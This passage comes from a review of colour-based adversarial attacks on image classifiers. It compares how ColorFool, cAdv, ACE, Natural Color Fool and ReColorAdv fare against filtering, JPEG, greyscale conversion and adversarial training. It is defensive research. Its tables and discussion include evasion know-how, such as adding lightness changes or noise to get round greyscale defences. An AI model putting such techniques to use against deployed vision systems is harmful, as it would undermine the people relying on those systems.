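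Reducing the number of colour levels has a similar weakness. With 4 bits per channel, there are 16 levels, 17 units apart. If noise changes a value from 100 to 104, both round to 102 and the change disappears. But if recolouring changes it from 100 to 160, the rounded values are 102 and 153, so 51 of the 60 units remain.

JPEG compression stores each small block of a picture as an average plus increasingly fine patterns, and it rounds the finest patterns the most. A new tint on a wall mainly changes the averages, which JPEG preserves well.

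Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the robustness of recolouring to its low spatial frequency, meaning that the colour change varies slowly across the picture. ColorFool adds the same shift to every pixel in a region. cAdv's changes are smooth because, as Bhattad and colleagues point out, its colorization network has learned that colours usually vary little within an object's boundaries.

The explanation fits adversarial colour enhancement (ACE) and Natural Color Fool less exactly. Their changes depend on each pixel's original value, so on a textured surface such as gravel they vary as finely as the texture does. But a filter that preserves the texture should also preserve most of the change, because the change follows the same pattern.

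### ColorFool and cAdv after filtering

In their paper on learnable filters, Shamsabadi and colleagues report results for ColorFool's ImageNet images at 14 filter settings. For each filter, the table gives each attack's success rate on ResNet-50 at the setting that worked best against that attack.

| Attack | No filter | Fewer colour levels | Median filter | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 61.8% | 54.6% | 60.6% |
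| Hue-saturation shift | 88.9% | 70.1% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 87.3% | 52.7% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 32.9% | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| SparseFool | 98.7% | 34.6% | 18.0% | 29.3% |

The two colour attacks did best with every filter. ColorFool's success rate was 54.6% after median filtering, slightly below the 60% that the original paper says it always exceeded.

ColorFool still lost more than a third of its success, but probably not because the filters removed its colours. JPEG compression at quality 100 hardly alters a picture, yet it cut ColorFool's success rate to 61.4%. Stronger compression did not lower the rate much further, with 60.6% at quality 75 and 66.4% at quality 25. By contrast, the Basic Iterative Method's success rate fell steadily from 83.7% at quality 100 to 38.1% at quality 25, as expected if JPEG was gradually removing its noise. ColorFool stops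 at the first colours that change the label, so many of its pictures probably fool the classifier by such a small margin that almost any further change makes them fail.

Very strong filters make every attack look successful because they ruin the picture. With one bit per channel, even DeepFool's success rate was 93.7%.

Filters can also be used to detect adversarial images. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the classifier on each picture before and after filtering and flagged the picture if its label probabilities changed a lot. They set the thresholds so that 5% of clean pictures would be flagged. In attacks on ResNet-50 with photographs of places, the filters together detected 25% of ColorFool's images, compared with 95% for the Basic Iterative Method and 99% for DeepFool.

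cAdv's results are more mixed. With the recommended colour hints from four clusters, 42.6% of its images still fooled ResNet-50 after JPEG compression at quality 75, compared with 12.7% for the Basic Iterative Method. cAdv also did better after a 3 by 3 median filter, at 40.8% against 21.6%. But a 2 by 2 median filter left both at 34.3%, and with 5 bits per channel the Basic Iterative Method was ahead, at 86.7% against 69.7%. Freer colours survived better. With hints from only one cluster, cAdv's rate after JPEG rose to 52.3%, while hints from all eight lowered it to 38.2%.

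Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by first adjusting the attacks to transfer about equally well. They then counted how many of the successful images still fooled the target after filtering. cAdv, ReColorAdv, ColorFool and AdvCF (the later version of ACE) withstood JPEG, median filtering, and random resizing and padding better than two noise-based attacks, but were more vulnerable to greyscale conversion.

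In all these filter tests, the attacker made the images without accounting for the filter. An attacker who planned for it should do better. ColorFool, for example, could query the classifier with the filter in place until a filtered image fools it. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) reports that JPEG compression and reduced colour depth were also weak defences against noise once the attacker had access to the network retrained for them, even when the attacker did not know which filter would be applied.

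### Filters that seem to help the attacker

Yuan and colleagues found that some defences raised Natural Color Fool's success rate. Without a defence, VGG-19 misclassified 57.7% of the images they made using Inception-v3. The error rate rose to 62.6% after JPEG compression, 66.2% after NRP (a network trained to remove adversarial noise) and 73.5% after ComDefend (a compression network built for the same purpose).

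They blame side effects of the defences. In a photograph of a great egret, JPEG and NRP suppressed details such as the feathers, while ComDefend added repeating patterns. Such damage makes the classifier less confident of the right label, so the new colours can more easily change its prediction.

The defences also raised VGG-19's error on clean pictures, from 11.4% without a defence to 17.4% with JPEG, 16.8% with NRP and 28.2% with ComDefend. The table subtracts these rates to show how many percentage points of error each attack added.

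| Attack | No defence | JPEG | NRP | ComDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 46.3 | 45.2 | 49.4 | 45.3 |
| Hue-saturation shift | 34.4 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| ColorFool | 20.4 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 37.6 |
| ACE | 12.7 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 19.2 |
| cAdv | 12.0 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 12.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

Most of the apparent boost to Natural Color Fool therefore comes from damage the defences do to any picture. The defences strengthened ColorFool more, since ComDefend almost doubled the errors that ColorFool added. None of the three defences reduced any attack's effect by more than about one point.

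### Greyscale conversion as a test of colour

If an attack works only through colour, converting its images to greyscale should remove its effect. Yuan and colleagues also ran this test on VGG-19. The last two columns again show the error after subtracting the error on clean images, which was 26.7% in greyscale.

| Attack | Error in colour | Error in greyscale | Points added in colour | Points added in greyscale |
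|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 26.7% | – | – |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 27.8% | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| ACE | 24.1% | 30.8% | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 31.1% | 20.4 | 4.4 |
| Hue-saturation shift | 45.8% | 33.6% | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9% | 34.4% | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 37.9% | 46.3 | 11.2 |

Converting the images to greyscale removed about 90% of the errors that cAdv had added, and between two thirds and four fifths of those added by ACE, ColorFool, the hue-saturation shift and Natural Color Fool. These attacks therefore rely mostly on changes in colour. The conversion hardly changed the effect of ReColorAdv, however. Zhao and colleagues also found that ReColorAdv withstood greyscale conversion best, and suggest that it relies more on brightness than on colour.

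The other differences probably also depend on how much each attack changes lightness, although Yuan and colleagues do not test this. cAdv keeps the lightness channel L and had almost no effect in greyscale. Natural Color Fool changes L as well as the tints, often strongly, and had the largest effect. The hue-saturation shift keeps V fixed but can still change lightness considerably. ACE's curves also change lightness, but its images were less effective even in colour. About a third of their effect remained in greyscale, compared with about a fifth of ColorFool's.

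ColorFool should have no effect at all in greyscale if it really kept lightness fixed. One reason it does have some is that image files cannot hold all the colours it produces, and replacing them can change their lightness. Another may be the conversion itself. Standard software computes grey as

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

which is not the same as L. An orange with values of 255, 165 and 0 becomes a grey of about 173, while a sky blue of 75, 197 and 248 becomes about 166, although both have an L of 75. Using L itself as the greyscale picture would eliminate this difference.

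### What greyscale costs

Greyscale conversion works much less well as a defence. It raised VGG-19's error on clean pictures by 15.3 points. For cAdv, ACE and ReColorAdv, the classifier made more mistakes on greyscale versions of the attacked images than on the colour versions. The conversion clearly lowered the total error only for the hue-saturation shift and Natural Color Fool.

How much accuracy a classifier loses on greyscale images depends on what it has to recognise. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks sorted pictures into 16 broad categories, and greyscale lowered their accuracy by only 4.81% on average. People's accuracy fell by 1.88%, which was not statistically significant. Among ImageNet's finer classes, the losses vary widely. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60 percentage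 points for fruit and 67 for prepared dishes, but only 3 for wheeled vehicles. Greyscale might therefore be acceptable for a program that recognises vehicles, but not for one that recognises food.

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, with and without adversarial training against ReColorAdv. These networks should adapt to greyscale better than VGG-19, but their accuracy on clean pictures still fell, as did their robustness to almost all the attacks tried. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that greyscale is not a viable defence against ReColorAdv, which can still change how light or dark each colour is.

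An attacker who expects greyscale conversion can target lightness from the start, for example with the lightness filter presented in *ALA* (2022). *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, which introduces an attack that moves only the colour channels, acknowledges that greyscale conversion could stop it. The paper suggests getting round this defence by adding small lightness changes or ordinary Lp-bounded noise.

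### Training on noise and training on colour

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, protects mainly against attacks of the same kind, as Shamsabadi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-110 on images from the Basic Iterative Method and added a loss meant to separate the network's internal representations of different classes. The Basic Iterative Method's success rate fell from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool's rose from 99.4% to 99.9% and the hue-saturation shift's from 86.7% to 96.6%.

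Zhao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on noise from the same method and another on AdvCF's colour changes. The table shows each network's accuracy, so higher figures mean a better defence.

| Training | Clean pictures | Basic Iterative Method | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| On noise | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
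| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% |

Training on AdvCF raised accuracy under that attack from 7.1% to 54.0%. It also helped substantially against ColorFool, which chooses colours in a completely different way. This is the best evidence that a classifier can learn to withstand recolouring. The attacks were aimed at the defended network, so the gains did not come from testing it on images made to fool a different network.

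This training lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8.4 points, nearly tripling the error rate from 4.4% to 12.8%. Accuracy also fell when AdvCF used a looser limit or more pieces in its curve than in training, and the training gave no protection against noise. But AdvCF generally needed stronger colour changes to fool the trained network, which could make its images easier for people to notice.

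Noise training made both groups' networks more vulnerable to ColorFool. This may be because a network trained to ignore fine detail relies more on large-scale cues, including colour, but neither group tested this. Noise training did help against ReColorAdv, whose changes Zhao and colleagues describe as more localised.

In two ImageNet tests, recolouring seemed to withstand noise training, but neither test let the attacker adapt to the defence. Bhattad and colleagues made cAdv images using an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on a ResNet-152 trained on adversarial images. The images fooled it 12.5% of the time, but they fooled an ordinary ResNet-152 only 14.1% of the time, so the low rate reflects poor transfer more than a good defence. Shamsabadi and colleagues made ColorFool images using an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on a version retrained on noise. More than half still fooled it,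 compared with fewer than 20% of DeepFool images.

Yuan and colleagues also tested networks that combine adversarial training with layers that remove noise from their internal features. One of them, a ResNeXt, misclassified 19.8% of clean images and 60.1% of Natural Color Fool's images, which were made using Inception-v3 and not adapted to the defence.

### Whether classifiers link colours to classes

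Recolouring may work because classifiers treat certain colours as evidence for certain classes. Bhattad and colleagues noticed this in the version of cAdv that alters the colorization network's weights. In the example of the car and the blue road, the target was "tench", and blue is common in pictures of that fish. Pictures they pushed towards "golf cart" took on a green tint, perhaps because most photographs of golf carts contain grass.

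These are selected examples, and the optimiser changed many colours at once, so they don't prove that the blue road alone caused the mistake. Research outside adversarial attacks gives broader support. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020), networks did best on objects in their normal colours, worse in greyscale and worst in wrong colours. This suggests that wrong colours mislead the networks as well as depriving them of useful information. People show the same order, but the differences are much smaller.

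The link between colour and label is very strong for some classes. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test that swapped the red, green and blue channels in two ways. The network recognised 31 pictures of redbones, a reddish breed of dog, before the swaps and none afterwards. It recognised 35 pictures in the "orange" class before the swaps, but only one of them afterwards, and only under one of the two swaps. Zebras and electric fans were among the least affected classes. Swapping channels also changes lightness, so hue may not explain the whole effect.

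Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when their network coloured grey photographs. The new colours helped a VGG classifier most on classes such as "green snake", "orange" and "goldfinch".

For most classes, classifiers rely less on colour than on other features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) compares the effects of shuffling patches of a picture, smoothing away its texture and removing its colour. Classifiers relied more on local shape than on colour for 94.2% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and more on texture than on colour for 77.6%. The exceptions included sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots, which have no obvious typical colour.

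This does not rule out class-colour links, because a classifier that can do without colour may still be misled by it. GoogLeNet recognised wheeled vehicles almost as well in greyscale as in colour, yet it labelled a car a "tench" when the road was recoloured blue. Converting an image to greyscale removes any colour evidence for the right label, but a blue road may add evidence for a wrong one.

Changing an image's tint alone seems rarely enough to make a classifier output a chosen label. When Bhattad and colleagues attempted this on ImageNet with the hue-saturation shift, they succeeded only 1.20% of the time. But the shift moves all hues together, so it cannot turn a road blue and leave the car unchanged.

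A direct experiment would colour the roads in many car photographs blue, without using a classifier to choose the shade, and measure how much the score for "tench" rises. Equally strong red and green tints would serve as controls. A simpler starting point is *The Shape of Events* (2026), which measures the accuracy of nine models on pictures whose hue is rotated in steps of 36 degrees. Recording which wrong labels appear at each angle would show whether particular colours favour particular classes.

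### Colour edges without lightness edges

Bhattad and colleagues also propose that cAdv exploits isoluminant colours, which differ in hue but not in lightness. In natural photographs, colour mostly changes at edges where lightness changes too, such as the outline of a red car against a grey road. cAdv can put a blue patch next to a grey one on an evenly lit wall. Such boundaries may be rare in ImageNet, so classifiers trained on it may respond to them unpredictably.

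The hypothesis fits how cAdv works, since the attack changes colour while keeping L fixed. Bhattad and colleagues saw isoluminant blobs in images from every version they tried. The hypothesis also fits the greyscale results, because an isoluminant boundary disappears when colour is removed. But converting to greyscale would also remove a misleading class colour, so we cannot use those results to tell the two explanations apart.

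The other attacks show that such boundaries are probably not necessary. The hue-saturation shift, ACE and Natural Color Fool give pixels of the same colour the same new colour, so they cannot create a blue patch on a uniformly grey wall. Yet the hue-saturation shift and Natural Color Fool added more errors on VGG-19 than cAdv did. These two attacks could still produce such a boundary by weakening an existing lightness edge and leaving a colour difference, but this seems unlikely to explain most of their success.

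Researchers could test whether missing lightness edges confuse classifiers by adding the same coloured patches to photographs in two ways, once with lightness (L) unchanged and once with a matching step in lightness at the border. If the hypothesis is right, the first version should cause more errors. A third version, with patches that fade into their surroundings, would show how many errors the colours cause without a sharp boundary.
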